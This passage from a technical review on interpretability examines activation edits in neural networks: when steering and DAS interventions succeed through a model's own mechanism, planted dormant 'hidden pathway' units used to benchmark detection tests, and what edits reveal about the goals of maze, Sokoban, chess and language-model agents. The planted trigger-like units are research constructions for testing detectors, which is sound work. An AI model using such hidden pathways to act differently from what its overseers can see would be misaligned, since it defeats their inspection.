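| Add −2 after each layer | +1 | −1 | +1.6 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −1.12 |
| Swap along (0.30, 0.95) | +0.24 | −1.39 | +1.31 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −1 |
| Swap both u and h | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Freezing components leaves early and late states mismatched. Range checks will miss this mismatch when each value is one the network produces naturally. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that interaction effects can involve pairs of components or larger groups, so checking each frozen component separately isn't enough either.

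**Repeated edits** can add up and push the activation beyond its natural range, as in the second row. The experimenter can at least detect this overshoot by comparing the activation's position along the pushed direction with its position in natural runs.

But the activation can also drift sideways, away from the natural activations, if those lie on a curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested straight-line edits on artificial data whose curvature the researchers could adjust. Stronger edits moved points further from the curved surface, and beyond a certain curvature straight-line edits failed badly. Adding the same vector at layer after layer is likely to make this drift worse, though the tests didn't involve repeated edits in a network whose later layers undo them.

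A DAS swap can't overshoot along its learned direction. Its risk is that the part it swaps and the part it leaves alone form an unnatural combination, as in the disc example. Training makes this risk more serious because it searches for any combination that gives the right output, including one that uses the kind of dormant pathway Makelov and Wu disagree about. In the third row of the table, the output is exactly right even though the state is unnatural at every site.

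Changing every copy of the variable to the same source value, as in the last row, is the least risky edit by these definitions, provided that the experimenter can find every copy and the new value is one that occurs in the unedited network. Erasing s by setting both copies to their average of zero would not meet the second condition, because the copies would agree on a value that s never has in the unedited network.

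## Testing whether an edit worked through the model's own mechanism

In the toy network, comparing every site with a natural run revealed which edits were unnatural. Nobody can do this by hand for a language model, so experimenters need a test that distinguishes edits that succeed through the model's own mechanism from those that succeed through a different one. To evaluate such a test, they need edits whose mechanism they already know. Liu and Chen created some by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

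### Planting hidden pathways

In their agreement task, the model should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are", not "is". In their gender task, it should continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he", not "she". The margin is the absolute difference between the two answers' logits. An edit succeeds if it makes the model prefer the source prompt's answer.

A planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP at the last token and computes

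a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a direction and b is a threshold just above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit outputs zero on all those prompts, so it can't affect the model's answers to them. An edit that pushes u·x over the threshold switches it on. Each altered model had 24 of these units, connected to the output in one of four ways:

| Pathway | What the planted units do | Effect on single neurons |
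|---|---|---|
| Silent | Write to the output directly | New units become active |
| Hijack | Drive one existing neuron | It can leave its natural range |
| Distributed | Drive 64 existing neurons | They can leave their natural ranges |
| In-range | Drive 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its natural range | None leaves its range |

Silent, hijack and distributed pathways are visible in single neurons. An in-range pathway produces only an unnatural combination of ordinary values.

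Rerunning an edit with the planted units off shows what they contributed. An edit is a wrong-mechanism success if, for example, it gives the source answer by a margin of 2, but the original answer wins by 1 with the units off. If the margin instead falls from 4 to 1, the edit still succeeds without the units, but they supplied three quarters of the margin. Liu and Chen call an edit pathway-dominated when the units supply more than half of the margin. They labelled about 1.4 million edits this way, across 928 configurations.

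### Distance at the edited site

The obvious test is to measure how far the edit moves an activation from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored each test by its AUROC, the probability that a random edit that succeeded through the wrong mechanism gets a higher score than a random edit that succeeded through the model's own. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface through the 30 nearest both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. The wrong-mechanism successes therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On the agreement task, neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62. The rough test that Grant and colleagues proposed, which adds the unnatural part of an edit to other activations, had AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87.

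Distance is useful in some cases. For visible pathways on the gender task, the same two measures scored 0.65 to 0.80 at finding pathway-dominated edits among all edits, including failures. Liu and Chen suggest that a genuine success often needs a large change, whereas a small change can trigger a planted unit. The benchmark probably contributes to this because its thresholds are only just outside the natural range. A pathway that needed a larger change might be easier to detect by distance.

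### The Hidden-Pathway Contribution test

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks downstream of the edit:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Make the edit and note which answer the model gives.
3. Repeat the edit, but force every later neuron into the range it has in natural runs with that answer.
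4. Measure how much of the margin disappears.

If D is the logit difference after the edit and D_clamped is the difference with the neurons held in range, then

HPC = max(0, sign(D) × (D − D_clamped)) / median |D| on natural prompts

For example, if clamping changes D from 3 to −1 and the median natural margin is 4, HPC is 1. Clamping blocks less of the variable's legitimate effect than freezing neurons at their clean values, because a clamped neuron can still move to any value that is normal for the new answer.

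For visible pathways, the AUROC among successful edits was between 0.82 and 1.00 for every model and task. The hijack and distributed results are more informative than the silent result, which is nearly guaranteed because the planted units' natural range is zero and clamping switches them off. The AUROCs are averages over configurations, and pooling the edits gives only 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-2 Small on the gender task. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

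In-range pathways are much harder to detect. Clamping neurons individually can't correct an unnatural combination of in-range values, so Liu and Chen also tried projecting each later layer's activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping. The table gives the AUROC among successful edits.

| Model | Task | Clamping only | Projecting, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Gender | 0.54 | 0.57 |
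| GPT-2 Small | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps in the larger models, but on Qwen's gender task no test was reliably better than chance.

Another problem is that clamping is itself an edit, so later components may compensate for it. Liu and Chen warn that this can exaggerate how much a decision depends on out-of-range activity. Clamping can also understate that dependence. In the toy network, the unnatural swap along (0.30, 0.95) takes the user component to −1.39 and the corrector to +1.31, whereas natural runs with an output of −1 have values of −1 and 0. Clamping both components changes the output from −1 to −1.12, so the margin grows and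 HPC is zero. Clamping the user component alone would have removed 0.27 of the margin, but clamping the corrector too removes its opposing effect and hides that loss.

### What learned edits find

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the gender task with visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. On the agreement task, the share was 0.2 to 7% in GPT-2 Small and 47 to 76% in Qwen. They attribute the low GPT-2 figures to a strong natural signal for agreement, which suggests that training leads DAS to use whichever route is easier.

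Restricted DAS makes the genuine route harder to use by excluding the site's 32 main directions of variation and the direction that DAS learns in the unaltered model. On the gender task with visible pathways, it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of examples, and 76 to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

The counterfactual latent loss acts at the edited site, whereas another approach penalizes unnatural activations in later MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, this penalty largely solved the problem for ordinary DAS. With visible pathways on the gender task, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the pathway-dominated share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The penalty can steer training towards a genuine route only if one is available, and it didn't solve the problem for restricted DAS, whose remaining successes were still 92–100% pathway-dominated.

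### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show whether a test can find an existing pathway, but not how often ordinary training creates one. To measure that, Liu and Chen applied HPC to the original models and calculated the share of successful edits that scored above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. This share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for whole-activation swaps, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS.

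Restricted DAS gave the same reassuring result in Pythia-6.9B. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction along with the learned one, the method succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of the 2,232 successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted successes on the agreement task scored above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. These cases all came from edits at the last token, which had pushed neurons that are active on natural inputs out of range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no planted unit to switch off to confirm the diagnosis. Restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of examples here, so even if every candidate is real, this is a warning about one unusual kind of edit.

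The low rates elsewhere do little to rule out wrong-mechanism successes through in-range pathways. In the altered models, a score above 1 caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80 to 94% of those through visible pathways. HPC also excludes attention and every token position except the last. All of this evidence comes from a single preprint that uses short template sentences and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

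### Comparing a learned edit with a whole swap

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a simpler control that does cover attention. It compares a learned edit with a swap of the entire activation at the same site. The full swap involves no training that could have found a hidden pathway.

For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation provably add up to the effect of the whole. If swapping one part moves the score by 3 and swapping the rest moves it by −2, swapping the whole activation moves it by 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the counterfactual answer becomes more probable, so it tends to select the part that adds 3 and leave out the part that subtracts 2.

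In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while swapping only the DAS direction there produced 86%. When they froze the later attention patterns, the DAS effect fell to 9%, so the learned edit had worked mainly by changing where later tokens attend.

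Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though the whole swap had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a swap at one other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small (the median was 4% of the total), and freezing attention removed three quarters of their sum. HPC would not detect this kind of pathway.

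An edit with a larger effect than the whole swap may still work through the network's own mechanism. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful also had a larger effect than its whole swap. When a whole swap fails, the network may still use the site, because later layers may have compensated for the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz draw the narrower conclusion that when the whole swap fails, success with a learned direction isn't evidence that the network uses the site.

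### Changing the context

If an edit really changes a variable, its effects should depend on what the model does next. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models to track a state through a series of moves. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The model wrote the bit down after each move, and the researchers edited the model's internal representation of the bit without changing the written token.

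In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the model gave the next bit that followed from the edited state on 80% of held-out items under one set of rules and 91% under another. With edits of the same rank in random subspaces, it did so on about 2%. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the result usually changed to match, which couldn't happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one fixed answer. They also inserted the activation from a real run whose next bit conflicted with the upcoming move. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the move on 80% of items and the inserted run's next bit on 20%.

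Researchers don't know the update rule for most variables, but they can often vary the answer format, as in the Alpaca experiment. Shih and colleagues did this with steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change behaviour. When they reassigned the output labels, the unedited models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones because it promoted a particular word rather than the idea of a correct answer.

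### Varying the size and direction

As a further control, based on the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, researchers can increase the edit gradually from the clean value to the source value and check whether the output follows. An effect that appears only beyond a full swap may not have come through the model's own mechanism. In Liu and Chen's experiments, directions learned in the unaltered models also triggered planted pathways when applied at up to four times normal strength. With visible pathways on the gender task, 31 to 77% of these successes were pathway-dominated.

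Ordinary steering edits can be much larger than the natural differences between prompts. Shih and colleagues built steering vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish, and added them to prompts with mismatched examples. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Shrinking them to the natural length reduced their effect from 54% of a reference edit's effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama to below 2% in both.

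The strong vectors didn't recreate the natural activation. But inserting the natural activation itself at that one layer also had almost no effect, perhaps because later layers could still use the mismatched examples at earlier tokens. A dose sweep at one site can therefore fail because later layers compensate, and it is more informative when combined with edits to the other copies of the information.

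If training chooses the size of an edit, the experimenter can at least cap it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) sets the cap at a high quantile of the changes that real swaps produce at the same site. Reversing the edit's sign is another useful test. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing either way along a supposed "correctness" direction had similar effects, which depended mainly on the size of the push. General disruption would produce the same pattern.

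Edits along random directions, like random erasures, are a fair control only if they match the size of the real edit. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) set activations to the average of the opposite class along a chosen direction. The two classes have nearly equal averages along a random direction, so the control barely changed the activations and never changed the model's decision. A direction for writing style was a much harder test. In one model, editing along it changed all 76 decisions, while editing along the direction under study changed only 9.

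One random direction isn't enough as a control, because the effect can vary widely between draws. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), three random draws at the same layer changed between 2% and 57% of answers. *PRISM* (2026) reports every random draw, scaled to the same length as the real edit, along with a direction fitted to shuffled labels.

### Edits that should do nothing

Replacing an activation with itself only tests the code. A more demanding control is to swap in an activation from an unrelated prompt. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), adding an average direction corrected 8 of 42 wrong answers, fewer than the 13 corrected by activations from random prompts.

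Researchers can also make the real edit where the hypothesis predicts no effect. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) studied a model after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. Patching layer 22 made the model recommend urgent care more often, while patching layer 3 had a negligible effect. Patching layer 22 in a second model, fine-tuned on correct advice, didn't make that model recommend urgent care more often.

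When an edit is learned, its control has to be trained too. *CausalGym* (2024) replaces the two correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", trains the edit again, and subtracts the resulting effect from the original one. The difference is a better measure of the variable than the raw score, because DAS can also learn to force arbitrary outputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz read the published scores as showing that DAS typically beat the whole-activation swap on this measure in only the two smallest of nine models.

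## What a lasting edit shows about an agent's goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as steps through a maze. Watching an agent often isn't enough to identify its goal, because different goals can lead to the same actions. If the cheese in an agent's training mazes was always near the top-right corner, the agent may have learned to seek the cheese or to seek the corner. Researchers could distinguish these goals by editing the agent's activations so that they represent the cheese in a different place, then observing where the agent goes.

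Inferring a goal from such an edit takes four premises:

1. The edit changes what the agent represents about the world, and the change lasts long enough to affect the choice of action.
2. The edit leaves the agent's goal and competence alone.
3. The hypothesised goal predicts a particular new action, which rival goals make unlikely.
4. The agent takes that action.

The evidence for a goal G over a rival G′ is then the ratio

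P(new action | edit, G) / P(new action | edit, G′)

Suppose the edit makes the network represent the cheese as being in a side passage. If a cheese-seeking agent would enter the passage 80% of the time and a corner-seeking agent 10%, then seeing the agent enter is evidence of 8 to 1 that it seeks cheese. If the cheese's new location is on the way to the corner, both agents would go there, so seeing the agent do so doesn't help tell which goal it has.

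### How each remedy can break the inference

Making an edit last secures only the first premise, and each way of doing so can undermine another.

Freezing later components may also freeze the components that work out a route. The agent would then repeat its old action even though it still seeks the cheese and represents its new location. To check for this, the experimenter can move the cheese in the input itself and freeze the same components at their values from the original maze. If the agent still heads for the old location, the freezing blocks more than compensation for the edit, and the edited run is not evidence about the agent's goal.

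Edits near the output may directly determine the action, as they could in Othello. If an edit writes "go left" into an agent's last layer, the agent goes left whatever its goal is. Besides stopping the edit early, the experimenter can test for this by keeping the represented location the same and rearranging the walls so that reaching it requires a different first step. An edit that only encodes "left" will then produce the wrong move.

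If a subspace found with DAS was trained to produce the action that the hypothesised goal predicts, using that action as evidence for the goal is circular, because training selected for it. Training on one behaviour and testing on another avoids this. If the agent can answer questions, the experimenter can train the subspace to change the agent's answer about where the cheese is, then test which way the agent walks. If the agent can only move, training can use junctions where the cheese is to the left or right, and testing can use junctions where the new location calls for a step up or down.

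### A maze agent with two goals

The cheese-or-corner problem comes from a real agent, which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. In 5,239 runs through new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. In many of the other runs, it went towards the corner.

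A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which the high activations follow the cheese. They replaced the values in all 11 at once with values from another maze, and checked whether the most probable action changed at the point where the routes diverge. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mostly affect this choice through the cheese's location, but they carry other information too.

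In mazes without cheese, the researchers also set a target location by hand, raising one activation at the target square in either a single channel or each of the 11. They scored the edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the shortest path to the target. On 13×13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 for the single channel and 0.695 for all 11. At those averages, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong turn 1.3% of the time with the single-channel edit and 2.6% with all 11, or about twice as often.

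Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms, which is plausible because the edits left the layer's other 117 channels alone. The edits may also have been weaker because a single raised activation is an unnatural way to represent cheese. Replacing the 11 channels' values with those recorded in the same maze with the cheese on the target square would show how much of the gap this explains.

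The hand edits also worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. When the swapped values came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. The agent has a second goal of reaching the top-right corner, so these failures don't necessarily show that later layers compensated for the edit.

It is also hard to change this agent's belief about where the cheese is without changing its goal. The agent is less likely to pursue cheese that is far away, and straight-line distance predicts its choice even after controlling for path length. An edit that moves the cheese in the agent's internal representation can therefore switch the agent from one goal to the other.

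Another edit shows how to tell a changed belief from a changed goal. Mini and colleagues subtracted a vector, the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. They reasonably conclude that the subtraction probably stops the agent from detecting cheese at one location, rather than from seeking cheese at all. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas an edit to the goal should work wherever the cheese is.

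### Plans that need repeated edits

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited a Sokoban agent's plans rather than its representation of the board. The agent is a recurrent network that carries its internal state between steps and updates it three times per step. For each square, linear probes could decode whether the agent would enter it and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. Other probes decoded where the agent would push a box from that square.

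Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, and the unedited agent took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates on 200 levels of each type, averaged over five probes.

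| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some of them must have worked often. The trained vectors still did much better. The edit specified only one square of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest and finish the puzzle, so it was still competent. The experiment shows that the plan guides the agent's actions. But both routes end with every box on a target, so the experiment can't distinguish between goals that both routes serve.

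Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits at every step, and the direction edit until the agent had used that square, so the success rates don't show whether the new plan would have lasted after a single edit. The network does keep revising its plans. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

If the agent returned to the short route after a single edit, it might have found the better plan again. Repeating the edit would then work by preventing the agent from replanning, which reduces its competence. Levels with two equally long routes could test this. A return to the original route there would suggest a mechanism that restores earlier values, because replanning would give the agent no reason to leave the edited route.

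### Board and skill in a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, edited both a model's representation of the board and its apparent competence. He trained two models, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in records of 16 million human chess games. To edit the board representation, he picked a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece at several layers. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions.

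In the 16-layer model, 92.0% of the moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit could have produced many of these legal moves merely by discouraging the model from moving that piece. Moves that are legal only if the piece is gone, such as moving another piece onto its square, are more informative. Since 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, between 6.6% and 14.6% of all its moves must have been legal only with the piece removed.

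Repeating the edit at several layers helped only a little, raising the success rate in the 8-layer model from 85.5% for the best single-layer edit to 90.4%. Editing the last layer alone succeeded 42.5% of the time, barely above the 41.0% without an edit, so writing directly to the output is a poor explanation for the edits' success. The edits were not perfectly specific. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

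The skill edit added or subtracted the difference between the model's average activations in games by strong and weak players. Karvonen measured the 16-layer model's win rate against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, over 5,000 games per condition:

| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

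More than 98% of the moves stayed legal, so checking legality would not have revealed that the edit had changed how well the model played. The model was trained to predict human moves, and the drop to 11.9% may mean that it was predicting those of weaker players. The drop does not show that the model had lost its ability or begun trying to lose. Games with random openings support this explanation, because a probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill and adding the skill vector restored much of the model's strength. An edit to what a model represents about the players can therefore look like a change in its competence or even its goal.

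Li and colleagues compared two Othello networks, one trained on random legal play and the other on about 112,000 games by expert players, who choose moves in order to win. The researchers used their edits to make saliency maps, which show how much each tile matters to a predicted move, and reported dramatic differences between the two networks' maps.

The difference might reflect strategy, but the expert network was also trained on far fewer games and followed the rules less reliably. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the other network, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of its tiles, compared with 1.7% for the other network. Training a third network on 112,000 random legal games would help separate the effect of strategy from that of limited training.

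### Language-model agents

Language-model agents also store information in the reasoning they write before they act. Two studies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in which the model moved through a text grid one step at a time, show that this makes its beliefs hard to edit.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, moved either the agent or the goal square in a second copy of the grid, then patched activations between the two runs. Patching one layer at a time did not change the action in any of 456 runs, even when the patch covered every token of the grid. Patching all layers at once changed the action, but only when the patch was applied at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action.

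We can infer little about the agent's goal from either success. Replacing the activations at every layer for the token before the action writes the output directly, and replacing them at every layer for the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid to read. In a control where the same action was right for both grids, patching left the action unchanged in all 144 runs, so it did not simply disrupt the model.

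In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared activation edits with edits to the written reasoning. They edited activations at up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, then made the model choose a move. Adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal length. Swapping a small subspace never produced the intended action, while swapping the whole state at those tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

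Changing the text was much more effective. When the prompt came from one decision and part of the reasoning came from another, the model gave the action from the second decision an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the original action 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence saying that the second-choice action was correct also switched the model's choice in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure, and more often where it had been less sure. So an edit that leaves the old reasoning in place leaves a strong influence on the action unchanged. But replacing the reasoning can also determine the action directly, since the new text may already state where to go.

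### When the agent goes to the old place

Suppose an experimenter edits an agent so that it represents the cheese at B instead of A, and the agent goes to A anyway. Later layers may have restored A as the cheese's location. The agent may seek A itself, as the maze agent often sought the corner. Or the new location may have lasted, but the edit disrupted planning and the agent fell back on its usual route. Three tests separate these explanations:

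| Test | Compensation | Different goal | Failed planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the real cheese at B, without an edit | Goes to B | Goes to A | Goes to B |
| Change every known copy of the location to B | Goes to B | Goes to A | Goes to A |
| Do the same, with B one step from the agent | Goes to B | Goes to A | Goes to B |

Moving the real cheese leaves no edit for later layers to undo, so it distinguishes compensation from a different goal. Changing every copy of its location distinguishes compensation from failed planning, but only if probes at unedited later sites confirm that the new location lasts. Putting B next to the agent distinguishes failed planning from a different goal, because the agent needs almost no planning to reach it. Blocking the usual route to A is a further check, because an agent that finds another way there can still plan.

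Arghal and colleagues built the first test into their patching experiment. They used only pairs of grids that required different moves, and only when the unpatched model chose a best move in both. The model could therefore plan in both grids and headed for the goal in each, so neither a different goal nor a general inability to plan explains the 456 failures. The most likely cause is an incomplete edit, since patching all layers at the grid's tokens worked.

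The edit may also come too late to change the agent's decision. In Okcu and colleagues' experiments, the model's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. After the edit, an agent might represent the cheese at B but still go to A because it had already decided to. One could test this by making the edit before the reasoning begins, or by deleting the reasoning and letting the model start again.

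Asking the agent where the cheese is can't settle the matter. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and still chose to walk into it. The researchers collected the reports in separate forward passes, so the model may have failed to act on a correct belief, or it may not have represented the wall correctly when it chose the move.

They also tried to measure such failures with a belief-action gap. If g is the value the agent appears to place on a state, the gap for a chosen action a is

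R = max over a′ of E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

where E averages over the possible current states, weighted by the probabilities that probes decode. A gap of zero means that no other action looks better given the decoded belief and values. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the agent's own choices, and their model predicted only 45.2% of held-out actions after reasoning and 29.2% before, when guessing among four moves would get 25%. A large gap could therefore mean that the agent failed to act on its belief, or that the researchers had misjudged what it valued.
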